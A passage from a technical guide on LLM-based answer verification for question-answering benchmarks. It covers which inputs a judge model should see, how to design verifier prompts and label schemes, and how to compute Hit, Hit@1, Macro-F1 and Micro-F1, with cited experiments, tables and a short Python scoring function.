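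By the same formulas, Qwen3-8B's *c* on Natural Questions fell from −0.50 to −1.39 when it read the traces, while Claude's rose from −0.37 to 0.64. But *d′* fell for both, from 1.02 to 0.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude. It also fell for the other three judges in the table of error rates, though for DeepSeek-V3.1 only from 1.49 to 1.40. The sample has just 116 correct answers, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that any of the five judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

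Cai and colleagues also found that only text arguing for the answer at hand made judges lenient. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and a chain of thought taken from a different question raised the false reject rate by 30.7 points, much like the sentences about the Earth and the Sun. Adding rhetoric to an explanation did not make judges any more lenient, so an honest generator that clearly explains its reasoning for a wrong answer can mislead a judge as well as a manipulative one can. On the main set, the exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hardly reacted to explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected more wrong answers with them but became more lenient on a separate dataset.

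### What changes when the verifier has the gold answer

A verifier that has the gold answer can reject the answer "Amanda Kessel" by comparing the two names, whatever the trace contains. Traces should therefore matter much less in reference-based verification.

An experiment in *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) supports this indirectly. Four judges used a reference text to decide whether an AI agent had filled in the right values when calling software tools. Replacing the correct value in the reference with a wrong one, and changing nothing else, reduced the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks. The reference clearly has a strong influence on the verdict, but it isn't the only influence. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with swapped gold answers, GPT-4o often relied on what it had learned in training instead. A trace that argues for the generator's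 answer could also lead the verifier away from the reference, probably most where the comparison needs judgment, as with a partial name or a rounded figure.

*VerifyBench* tests this more directly. Its verifiers were given the gold answer and either the extracted final answer or the full response, which averaged 4,553 tokens. The questions were expert-level science and maths, and human experts labelled the answers as correct or incorrect. xVerify-9B-C, a model trained for this kind of grading, was right 89.07 percent of the time with extracted answers and 90.96 percent with full responses. So the full response did no overall harm here and may have helped a little.

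This doesn't show that the reasoning was useful. A full response also helps when the extraction script picks up the wrong text or cuts off a unit. The annotators also saw the complete response and could consider intermediate steps, which favours a verifier given the same text. The accuracy figures could also hide a shift like the one Cai and colleagues found. The result is reassuring for trained verifiers on technical questions, but it provides little evidence about whether a fluent trace can lead a general-purpose judge to accept a wrong name.

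Published pipelines differ in what they show the verifier. *xVerify* (2025), which introduced the model above, gives a practical reason for reading whole responses: existing methods struggle to find the final answer in long responses full of intermediate steps and self-reflection. The reference-based prompt in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) includes the response but tells the judge to compare only the final answer and ignore errors in the reasoning. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) has the same rule but also checks whether the response breaks off, loops, or gives an answer and then negates it, which a verifier can't do from an extracted answer alone.

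*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) withholds the thinking traces from its judge "to avoid potential biases". The judge receives only the question, the gold answer and the predicted answer, and replies "YES" or "NO". Luo, Wu and colleagues didn't test whether this improved the verdicts, but the precaution seems sensible. Their judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a Llama model of the same size was among the most lenient judges on Natural Questions, where it accepted 93.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers once it could read the traces.

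Withholding the trace is also more reliable than telling the verifier to ignore it. Tu and colleagues asked their judges only whether the answer was correct, but the traces still changed many verdicts. Cai and colleagues warned their judges, but the warnings gave only limited protection, which varied by model.

### Stated confidence

A confidence score could help a verifier that has no gold answer if the generator is less confident when it is wrong, but many generators are not. Luo and colleagues compared models after different kinds of training, using questions that the models either all got right or all got wrong. The model trained only to be correct had an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong, a difference too small to be useful to a verifier. The model trained with their own method, which rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones, averaged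 0.89 when right and 0.52 when wrong.

Verifiers may also react to confident wording even when it is uninformative. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that various judges were not robust to phrases expressing certainty or doubt in the responses they graded.

Luo and colleagues measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is another reason to keep confidence away from the judge. If the judge had seen the confidence and become more lenient towards confident answers, the confidence scores would have looked better than they were. Their parser stores the answer and the confidence in separate fields, so it is easy to send the judge only the answer. But the verifier needs to see any hedge that is part of the answer, because "Either Mobile or Atlanta" is a different claim from "Mobile".

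### Model names

If the verifier knows which model wrote an answer, it can use the name as evidence, since answers from a strong model are more likely to be correct. It would then be grading partly on reputation, when the evaluation is meant to measure how good the model is.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The same sets scored about 4.9 when the prompt described them as the judge's own selection and about 4.5 when it credited another language model. All ten models gave higher scores to the sets labeled as their own. Naming a specific model can have a larger effect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the preference score for Claude's text fell from 60 percent when it was correctly labeled to 18.48 percent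 when it was labeled as Gemini's.

Both experiments asked for opinions about quality, and a label can affect those more than it can affect a comparison with "A. S. Byatt". But removing the name has no downside. A script should also look for it in file paths and in the response itself, where models sometimes state their names.

### Retrieved passages

The verifier needs to see the retrieved passages to decide whether they support the generator's answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a price range per square foot.

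Across three judges and a larger set of claims, showing the judges the source raised balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it does not flag, so chance is 0.5. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, and placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

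An answer can be supported by the retrieved evidence and still be incorrect. If the retriever returns a web page that credits *Possession* to Iris Murdoch, the answer "Iris Murdoch" is faithful to the page but wrong. A verifier that reads this page alongside the gold answer has two conflicting sources, one of which came from the system under test. Retrieved passages might occasionally help the verifier recognise an alternative name, but a list of aliases from the knowledge graph can do that without relying on the generator's retriever.

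Kumar and colleagues found that, in news summarisation, adding a correct reference summary alongside the source article removed 82 percent of the precision gained from the article. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. An evaluator who wants to check both correctness and support should probably use separate calls.

### When to show the trace anyway

The verifier has to read the trace if the evaluator wants to grade the reasoning, such as when evaluating a tutoring system or testing whether a model followed a required method. The reasoning should then be graded separately from the answer, because faulty steps can lead to a correct answer. Rejecting such an answer would be a false reject if the score is meant to measure correct answers.

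Some models are bad at this kind of grading. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write answers with explanations and then judge their own work. When the models were asked for a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, agreement between the two steps ranged from chance level for GPT-5 to perfect for GPT-4o. A low score could also mean that the model failed to make the explanation wrong, so the test doesn't measure judging skill alone. But the spread is wide enough that an evaluator should test a judge on known examples before trusting it to grade reasoning. Tu and colleagues add that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct probably can't check the steps behind it.

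The case for showing the trace is also stronger when no gold answer exists, because the verifier then has little else to go on. With the trace, it might catch an arithmetic error or a rival date like Toyota's 1957. However, the DeepSeek traces made every judge tested far too lenient. Having the judge commit to its own answer first may offer some protection. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that did this had a false accept rate of only 1.2 percent in an audit of 128 items, although Cai and colleagues got inconsistent results from a similar step.

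The table below applies to a verifier that has gold answers and whose verdicts will go into a correctness score.

| Input | Default | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Pass | It determines what counts as the same answer. |
| Gold answers and aliases | Pass | The verifier compares the response with these. |
| Extracted final answer | Pass | Include any hedge or negation that changes the claim. |
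| Full final message, without the trace | Pass for a stated purpose | Use it when extraction fails, or to detect broken-off and self-contradicting responses. |
| Reasoning trace | Strip | Pass it in a separate call to grade the reasoning, or if no gold answer exists. |
| Stated confidence | Strip | Store it separately to study whether the generator knows when it is wrong. |
| Model name | Strip | Keep it in the log under a neutral identifier. |
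| Retrieved passages | Strip | Pass them in a separate call to check whether the evidence supports the answer. |

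## Writing the verifier's instructions and choosing the model

After choosing the verifier's inputs, the evaluator needs to include rules in the prompt for how the verifier should use them. Small differences in these rules can change a verdict even when the model and the answer stay the same.

### The question and the gold answers

*Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai et al., 2025) tested whether a verifier agrees with human graders more often when its prompt includes the question. Human annotators labeled 330 answers about companies' climate reports as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and language models then graded the same answers against the gold answers. Llama 3.1 8B matched the human label for 50.0 percent of answers without the question in its prompt and 54.2 percent with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, reached 68.7 percent with the question.

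Adding the question gained only 14 answers, and Mankour and colleagues did not test Claude without it. The choice of model mattered more here. But the question is easy to include, and some verdicts depend on it. For example, if a question asks only for an episode's title, an answer without the episode number is complete, even if the gold answer contains both.

The prompt should distinguish aliases of one gold answer, such as "Germany" and "Deutschland", from separate gold answers, such as "Germany" and "France". A flat list hides this difference, so it is better to put each gold answer on its own line with its aliases in brackets. The prompt should also specify whether one gold answer is enough. Liu and colleagues accept any one of several listed answers unless the question explicitly asks for more.

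### Rules for hard cases

Many evaluators reuse existing prompts, and the rules in these prompts can differ. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025), a benchmark about recent news, uses a prompt from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search system for research agents, uses one from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions.

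**More or less specific answers.** The LiveNewsBench prompt accepts "San Francisco" when the gold answer is "San Francisco, California" and the question asks for a city. The CORE prompt accepts answers that are more precise than the gold answer if the extra details are correct, so the verifier has to check details the gold answer doesn't contain. It can probably confirm that Mobile is in Alabama, but its judgment may be unreliable for an obscure village. Aliases that include the state or country reduce this problem.

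**Numbers.** The LiveNewsBench prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. One of Liu and colleagues' prompts allows an error of 1 percent instead. Neither rule is always stricter than the other:

| Gold answer | Response | Last significant figure | Within 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120k citations | 124k | accept | reject |
| 1.73 m | 1.75 m | reject | reject |
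| 1.2742e+07 m (the earth's diameter) | 7,918 miles | reject | accept |

The third response fails the significant-figure rule because 7,918 miles is about 12,742.8 km, which rounds to 12,743. The LiveNewsBench prompt also contradicts itself, because one of its worked examples accepts 1.75 for 1.73 m. The CORE prompt allows "a small margin of error" but doesn't define it. A percentage tolerance should never apply to years, because a 1 percent tolerance on a gold answer of 1957 accepts every year from 1938 to 1976.

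**Hedging between candidates.** Under the LiveNewsBench prompt, an answer can express doubt and still be correct if it commits to the gold answer. If the gold answer is Mobile, "Probably Mobile, but I'm not sure" would pass, while "either Mobile or Atlanta" would fail. Under the CORE prompt, any ambiguity makes an answer incorrect. When a response changes course, Liu and colleagues count only the final answer, so a model gets credit for correcting its own mistake but not for a correct answer it later abandons.

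**Correct answers with false additions.** The LiveNewsBench prompt tells the grader to mark "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" incorrect when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, because Susan is not one of them. This is sensible when the grader gives one verdict on the whole response, but grading each item keeps more information when the response is a list of separate answers.

**Refusals.** "I don't know" is not a wrong answer, but it isn't a correct one either. How much this matters depends on the labels.

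### How many labels?

A binary scheme has only the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The LiveNewsBench prompt adds "not attempted" for responses that neither contain the full gold answer nor contradict it. An evaluator could also use four labels: correct, partial (some of the required answer), hedged (the gold answer among alternatives) and incorrect. The table shows how responses to the question about Obama's children are labeled under the last two schemes. A binary scheme would mark all of them incorrect.

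| Response | Correct / incorrect / not attempted | Four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Malia | incorrect | partial |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | not attempted | partial |
| Malia and Sasha, or maybe Malia and Jackie | incorrect | hedged |
| I don't know | not attempted | incorrect |

The label for refusals is useful when comparing a cautious generator with one that always guesses, because binary verdicts don't separate refusals from wrong answers. Suppose one generator answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. A second answers 55 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines the remaining 40. The first has the higher accuracy, 60 percent against 55, but the second answered 92 percent of the questions it attempted correctly, and many users would prefer it.

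Labels for partly correct answers are harder to apply consistently. In Mankour and colleagues' data, Claude and the human annotators disagreed on 103 of the 330 answers, and in 81 of these cases one of them had chosen "incomplete". Of the 63 answers the humans labeled incomplete, Claude gave only 24 the same label. Merging "incomplete" with "correct" raises agreement from 68.7 to 83.9 percent. On this looser measure, even Llama reaches 82.4 percent when it is not shown the question. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the label scheme.

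In the same data, the error rates depend on how incomplete answers are labeled. Mankour and colleagues report false accepts of 5.5 percent and false rejects of 16.4 percent, but they divide both counts by all 330 answers. If incomplete answers count as wrong, Claude's false accept rate is 11.5 percent (18 of 156) and its false reject rate is 31.0 percent (54 of 174). If they count as correct, the rates are 10.8 and 18.1 percent.

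Liu and colleagues' "invalid" label is also difficult for general models. On their benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.4 percent with two labels to 67.7 percent with three. A script can catch many cut-off responses more reliably, for instance by checking whether the generator reached its token limit.

It seems best to use only labels that affect the score or a decision. For short factual answers, these are usually correct, incorrect and not attempted.

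### Two prompt designs

The LiveNewsBench prompt explains grading mostly through examples. It lists sample responses under each label with the reasons they belong there, adds notes on numbers, omissions and misspelled names, and tells the grader to answer with a single letter. This makes it fairly clear how to grade hedges and refusals, but an evaluator who wants different rules has to change the examples too.

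The CORE prompt has no examples. The verifier first extracts the final answer from the response, then repeats the gold answer, explains whether the two match, and ends with "yes" or "no". It also copies out any confidence that the generator stated. This makes the record easier to audit, because a script can check that the extracted answer appears in the response and that the verifier copied the gold answer correctly. But the verifier can see the gold answer while extracting, which could influence what it extracts. A separate extraction step avoids this risk.

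| | LiveNewsBench | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | correct, incorrect, not attempted | yes, no |
| Hard cases | worked examples and notes | short general rules |
| Output | one letter | extracted answer, explanation, verdict, confidence |
| Refusals | usually "not attempted" | "no" |
| Judge model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort |

The CORE prompt requires an explanation before the verdict, and this requirement may itself affect reliability. Vuong and colleagues chose GPT-5.5 so that none of the models under test would grade its own answers.

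### Why forbid the verifier to solve the problem?

The CORE prompt tells the verifier not to attempt the problem or argue for any answer other than the gold one. Liu and colleagues' prompt goes further and tells the verifier never to question the gold answer.

If the verifier works out its own answer, it has two references, and they may conflict. For example, if it wrongly answers that Iris Murdoch wrote *Possession*, it might reject "Dame A. S. Byatt", or accept "Iris Murdoch" despite the gold answer. It would also make more errors on difficult questions, even though comparing two names should be no harder there than on easy ones. The instruction not to work out an answer may not be enough, as Lee and colleagues' experiment with swapped gold answers showed for GPT-4o. And when the gold answer is wrong, a verifier that follows the instruction will grade against the wrong answer.

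Without a gold answer, the judge has nothing to compare a solution with, so the opposite instruction can help. In *LIBRA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had models judge solutions to hard maths problems without a reference. Their prompt tells the judge to write its own answer first and then compare. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B correctly identified 68.0 percent of the wrong solutions, against 56.1 percent with a prompt from another project, and it did slightly better on correct solutions too. GPT-4.1 did no better with it. The two prompts also differ in other ways, such as their scoring scales, so solving first may not explain all of Qwen3-32B's gain.

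### A short prompt

The following prompt combines these choices for short factual answers:

```text
Decide whether the candidate answer matches a gold answer.

Question: {question}
Gold answers, one per line, with other names in brackets:
{gold_answers}
Candidate answer: {answer}

- Treat the gold answers as correct. Do not work out your own.
- Accept other names, spellings, translations and units.
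- Accept extra detail unless it conflicts with the gold answer.
- Reject an answer too vague to identify the gold answer.
- Accept quantities within 1% of the gold value.
  Years and dates must match.
- Reject an answer that offers alternatives without choosing.
- If the candidate gives no answer, return NO_ANSWER.

Return only ACCEPT, REJECT or NO_ANSWER.
```

For toy question 2, "Where is JaMarcus Russell from?", the gold answer is "Mobile". The rules call for these verdicts:

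| Candidate answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile, Alabama | ACCEPT | The extra detail fits the gold answer. |
| Alabama | REJECT | It doesn't identify the city. |
| Mobile or Atlanta | REJECT | It doesn't choose. |
| Mobile, Georgia | REJECT | The state is wrong. |
| I'm not sure | NO_ANSWER | It names no place. |

"Alabama" is a true answer to the question as asked, so another evaluator could reasonably accept it. The verifier could miss the error in "Mobile, Georgia" because the gold answer alone doesn't show that the state is wrong. Adding "Mobile, Alabama" as an alias would make the conflict visible.

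### Exact match first, then a model

Many answers need no verifier. A cascade checks answers by exact match first and sends only those that don't match to a language model, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. This saves model calls and prevents the model from rejecting answers identical to the gold answer.

They call their version LLM-Assisted Semantic Match. It raised accuracy and Hit@1 by 5.3 points each, and F1 by 5.0 points, for GPT-4o's answers on FreebaseQA.

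A cascade can't lower a score, because every answer keeps the credit that exact match gave it. The size of the gain depends on both the correct and the wrong answers among the failures:

$$\text{gain} = (1-\text{FR})\,M + \text{FA}\,W$$

*M* is the share of all answers that are correct but fail exact match, and *W* is the share that are wrong and fail it. FR and FA are the model's false reject and false accept rates on answers that fail exact match.

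On FreebaseQA, 9.6 percent of answers failed exact match. A perfect verifier would produce the 5.3-point gain if 5.3 percent of all answers were correct but worded differently. If every failed answer were actually wrong, the same gain would come from a verifier that accepted 55 percent of them. Flipping a coin for each failure would add about 4.8 points. Many of the recovered answers are probably correct, because exact match often rejects valid names, but we can't tell how many from the gain alone. Zhang and colleagues describe no human check of these verdicts.

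The gains also varied between generators. On KGQAGen-10k, they ranged from 2.4 points for GPT-4o with the relevant facts in its prompt to 10.2 for ToG, a system that searches the graph. Two small Llama models swapped places in the ranking. GPT-4o-mini also graded its own answers, but there is no obvious sign of bias towards them. It recovered roughly 15 percent of the accuracy that its own answers had lost under exact match, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4.1's answers.

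The cascade normally skips exact matches, but an evaluator can send a sample of them to the verifier to estimate its false reject rate. Any rejection is almost certainly an error, at least relative to the gold answer. Exact matches are the easiest correct answers, so the estimate will be too low for correct answers that are worded differently. To estimate the false accept rate, people still need to check some of the answers that failed the exact match but that the verifier accepted.

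### General models and trained verifiers

The verifier can be a general model with a suitable prompt or a smaller model trained only to grade. CompassVerifier, a family of trained verifiers from Liu and colleagues, comes in versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

To test verifiers, Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench from more than 1.3 million responses by 53 models to questions in maths, science, general knowledge and reasoning. They removed the easy cases in two steps. First, three Qwen2.5 models graded each response, and the team discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest with several prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data, and people labeled about 5,000 of the others. After further filtering, the benchmark has 2,817 responses, of which 1,092 are correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid.

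The figures below are accuracies that count invalid responses as incorrect. All the verifiers gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The last column covers 354 short text answers, the type closest to names from a knowledge graph.

| Verifier | Average of four domains | Short text answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 79.0% | 58.8% |
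| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 78.8% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 88.4% |

The benchmark contains only responses that other verifiers disputed, so GPT-4.1 would almost certainly be right more than 81 percent of the time on a normal set of answers. The selection puts Qwen2.5-7B at a particular disadvantage, because for each remaining response, at least one of the three Qwen2.5 models had to be wrong. A verifier that rejected every response would score about 61 percent.

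The benchmark also favors CompassVerifier, because most of the model's training data came from the same pipeline and follows the same grading rules. But CompassVerifier still leads on the harder part of VerifyBench, which a different team built. CompassVerifier-32B scored 89.7 percent on it and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8 percent. With VerifyBench's own prompt, they scored 86.8 and 78.6 percent, and the xVerify models could not follow the unfamiliar instructions at all.

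Trained verifiers have less of an advantage on short factual answers than their average scores suggest. CompassVerifier-7B beat GPT-4.1 by 4.5 points on short text, or about 16 responses, and the 3B version did worse than GPT-4.1. The general models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better. A trained verifier is a good choice when an evaluator has millions of answers to grade or needs to run the model locally, provided the verifier's built-in rules suit the task. A current general model is probably better when the evaluator has special rules, such as an unusual numerical tolerance.

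### Versions, temperature and unreadable verdicts

A provider can change the model behind a general name like "GPT-4o", which could change the scores of later systems even if they are no better. Liu and colleagues therefore name dated versions, such as GPT-4o-2024-08-06. The log should record this version along with the full prompt and settings. If the provider retires the model, an evaluator who kept the generators' responses can grade them all again with a new model.

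Liu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0 for grading. This makes verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate, and hosted models may still vary slightly between runs.

The script that reads the verdicts can introduce errors. The LiveNewsBench prompt and one of Liu and colleagues' prompts each specify the verdict as a word in one place and a letter in another. If the verifier outputs "CORRECT" and the script reads only the first letter, the script records C, which means "not attempted" in one prompt and "invalid" in the other. A script that searches for "CORRECT" will also find it inside "INCORRECT". The labels ACCEPT, REJECT and NO_ANSWER avoid both problems, but the script should still require the whole output to equal one of them.

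Some of the verifier's outputs will fit no label. Vuong and colleagues retry failed requests to the verifier. If the error persists, the answer gets no credit but stays in the denominator. Dropping such cases can inflate the score. If the verifier accepts 700 of 1,000 answers and 20 verdicts are unreadable, dropping those 20 gives 71.4 percent instead of 70.0. Counting them as wrong can lower the generator's score because of the verifier's failures, so the evaluator should also publish how many there were. Readers can then work out that the score would lie between 70.0 and 72.0 percent if every verdict were readable. Retries should depend only on whether the script can read the output, not on the verdict.

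## Computing Hit and Macro-F1 from the verdicts

Once every answer has a verdict, a script combines the verdicts into a score. If each question had one gold answer and each response gave one answer, the score would be the share of answers the verifier accepted. When a question has several gold answers, a response can be partly right, and the metrics below differ widely in how much credit a partly right response gets.

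### Scoring one question

Let *S* be the set of answers in the response, *G* the set of gold answers, and *m* the number of gold answers that the response contains, according to the verifier. Then

$$P = \frac{m}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|S|+|G|}$$

Precision, *P*, is the share of the given answers that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of the gold answers that the generator found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The last form of F1 is the most convenient in code because it also works for a refusal. When *S* has no answers, precision would be 0/0, but this form gives 0.

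Toy question 1 has five correct answers, the neighbours of Switzerland, and the generator answered "Deutschland, France, Italy, Spain". A good verifier accepts all of these except Spain, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 6/9, or 0.667. Exact match also rejects Deutschland, which lowers F1 to 4/9, or 0.444.

### Scoring a whole dataset

Four metrics combine the results of *N* questions. Hit, as before, counts the questions with at least one correct answer in the response, and Hit@1 counts those whose first answer is correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the individual questions. Micro-F1 adds up the counts from all questions before it computes a single F1:

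$$\text{Hit} = \frac{\text{questions with } m_i \ge 1}{N}, \qquad \text{Macro-F1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{2m_i}{|S_i|+|G_i|}, \qquad \text{Micro-F1} = \frac{2\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i |S_i| + \sum_i |G_i|}$$

The table applies them to the three toy questions. In the last column, the verifier makes one mistake, accepting Iris Murdoch as the author of *Possession*.

| | Exact match | Correct verifier | One false accept |
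|---|---|---|---|
| F1, question 1 (Switzerland) | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| F1, question 2 (JaMarcus Russell) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F1, question 3 (*Possession*) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hit | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Hit@1 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.148 | 0.556 | 0.889 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.308 | 0.615 | 0.769 |

The responses are the same in all three columns, so the change in Macro-F1 from 0.148 to 0.889 comes only from the grader. With thousands of questions, one grading mistake would matter far less, but a steady rate of mistakes would still change the score.

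Macro-F1 also depends on how answers are extracted. The table treats "Mobile, Alabama" as one answer. If a script splits it at the comma, the correct verifier accepts "Mobile" and rejects "Alabama". F1 on question 2 then falls to 0.667, which lowers the verifier's Macro-F1 from 0.556 to 0.444. For exact match, the same split raises Macro-F1 from 0.148 to 0.370.

Macro-F1 gives every question the same weight, while Micro-F1 gives more weight to questions with many answers. Suppose nine questions have one gold answer each and the generator gets them all right. A tenth question has 100 gold answers, and the generator gives ten of them and nothing else. Macro-F1 is 0.918 and Micro-F1 is 0.297.

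Such gaps occur in practice. Li and colleagues added Micro-F1 to their results because the number of gold answers varies so much between questions. RoG-Joint, the version of RoG trained on both WebQSP and CWQ, had a Macro-F1 of 72.0 percent but a Micro-F1 of only 47.7 percent on WebQSP-sub, their subset of WebQSP. This is probably because it does much worse on questions with many answers.

WebQSP-sub leaves out the questions whose gold answers are missing from the graph. This is reasonable when testing a system that has to answer from the graph, but it raises the scores. RoG-Joint's Hit is 86.7 percent on the full test set and 88.9 percent on WebQSP-sub. On CWQ, the same filter raises its Hit from 61.9 to 66.2 percent. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of questions and the rule for leaving any out.

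### What Hit leaves out

A response counts as a Hit if it contains a right answer, even if it also contains wrong ones. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, give the example of an agent that answers "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup. Brazil won, so the response is a Hit, and the formula gives it an F1 of 0.667. Gupta and colleagues still treat it as a failure, because the question has a single answer and the agent did not choose one.

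One benchmark has 900 research questions for agents that search the web, and many of the questions call for a complete list. Its paper reports average F1, the percentage of responses that match the gold set exactly, and the percentage that contain no correct answer. Hit is 100 minus the last percentage.

| Agent or model | Hit | F1 | Exactly the gold set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 90.1% | 81.9% | 66.1% |
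| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 85.9% | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 87.2% | 76.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 80.1% | 73.2% | 59.4% |

The leading agent found at least one correct answer for nine questions in ten but gave the complete and correct set for only two in three. The ranking also depends on the metric. Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5 on Hit and F1 but returns the complete and correct set less often.

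Hit and F1 can be close if a system tends to find either all of a question's correct answers or none of them. *BYOKG-RAG* retrieves answers partly by following chains of relations in the graph, and each chain returns every entity at its end. On the WebQSP questions for which its chains could run, its Hit was 80.2 percent and its F1 was 78.8 percent.

Two systems can have nearly the same Hit and Macro-F1 but differ in how often they make things up. On WebQSP-sub, RoG-Joint and SubgraphRAG with Llama 3.1-8B score 88.9 and 88.6 percent for Hit, and 72.0 and 72.1 percent for Macro-F1. But Li and colleagues also computed a score that penalises a wrong answer more than a missing one, and on this score SubgraphRAG gets 82.4 and RoG-Joint 76.1.

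### Metrics that share a name

Hit@1 cannot be higher than Hit, and the two are equal only if the generator's first answer is correct whenever any of its answers is. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that the scores published as Hit@1 for the earlier systems in their comparison were actually Hit. For RoG-Joint on WebQSP-sub, Hit is 88.9 percent and Hit@1 is 82.6 percent, so labeling Hit as Hit@1 would overstate the system's Hit@1 by 6.3 points.

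Confusing Hit with Hit@1 can change a ranking. On the same questions, SubgraphRAG with Llama 3.1-70B has a Hit of 87.9 percent and a Hit@1 of 85.9 percent, so it trails RoG-Joint by 1.0 point on Hit but leads by 3.3 points on Hit@1. If RoG-Joint's Hit of 88.9 percent is mislabeled as Hit@1, RoG-Joint wrongly appears to lead by 3 points on that metric.

In 2025, *BYOKG-RAG* still confused the two labels, listing the same 86.6 percent as Hit in its main results and as Hit@1 in an appendix. The main text defines the metric as whether the model generates any correct answer, so the figure is most likely a Hit. For medical questions, the paper also reports a "Hit@2", which counts a question as correct if either the answer based on the graph or the model's original answer without it is correct.

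*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) defines "Hits" as at least one correct answer, but uses the same word for retrieval. On GTSQA, its dataset of questions about Wikidata, SubgraphRAG retrieved a gold answer somewhere among its 200 triples for 85.3 percent of the questions, and GPT-5-mini then answered 78.2 percent of the questions correctly from those triples. Both figures are Hits, but only the 78.2 percent measures the answers. The same table gives SubgraphRAG an F1 of 2.5 percent, which measures the retrieved triples. It is low because a typical question needs about three triples, so nearly all of the 200 count as wrong.

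"Macro-F1" has a second meaning. In classification, it is the average of the F1 scores for each class, and researchers can use it to compare a verifier's verdicts with human labels. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 665 of 700 correct answers and 30 of 300 wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.953 for the class "correct" and 0.893 for the class "incorrect", so its Macro-F1 is 0.923. This number measures how good the verifier is, while the 0.556 in the toy table measures how good the generator is. A paper that reports both should define each one.

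### Why recall needs a matching

A verifier that marks each item in the response as correct or incorrect provides enough information to compute precision but not recall. Suppose the response about Switzerland's neighbours is "Germany, Deutschland, Allemagne, the Federal Republic of Germany, BRD". A good verifier accepts all five items because each is a name for Germany. The response names only one of the five neighbouring countries, but if the script takes the number of accepted items as *m*, precision, recall and F1 are all 1, and a sixth name for Germany would raise recall to 1.2.

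To avoid this, the script must record which gold answer each item matches and count each gold answer only once. In the example, *m* is then 1. The evaluator also has to decide how to treat the four repeated names. If they stay in *S* as wrong answers, F1 is 2/(5+5), or 0.2. If the script merges the repeats with the first mention, F1 is 2/(1+5), or 0.333. Merging seems better for measuring the generator's knowledge, but counting repeats as errors makes sense if the user needs a list without duplicates.

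Aliases in the gold file cause the opposite problem. If the file lists "A. S. Byatt" and "Antonia Susan Byatt" as two gold answers, a generator that gives only one of these names has a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.667, even though its answer is fully correct. Both the file and the verifier's prompt should therefore group each entity's aliases.

A simple solution is to number the gold answers and have the verifier return the number of the one that an item matches, or nothing if there is no match. A short script can then compute all four metrics:

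```python
def scores(questions):
    # q["matches"]: for each answer in order, the number of the
    # gold answer it matches, or None. q["gold"]: how many gold
    # answers the question has (at least one).
    hit = hit1 = macro = found = given = gold = 0
    for q in questions:
        matches, g = q["matches"], q["gold"]
        m = len({x for x in matches if x is not None})
        n = len(matches)
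        hit += m > 0
        hit1 += n > 0 and matches[0] is not None
        macro += 2 * m / (n + g)
        found, given, gold = found + m, given + n, gold + g
    N = len(questions)
    return hit / N, hit1 / N, macro / N, 2 * found / (given + gold)
```

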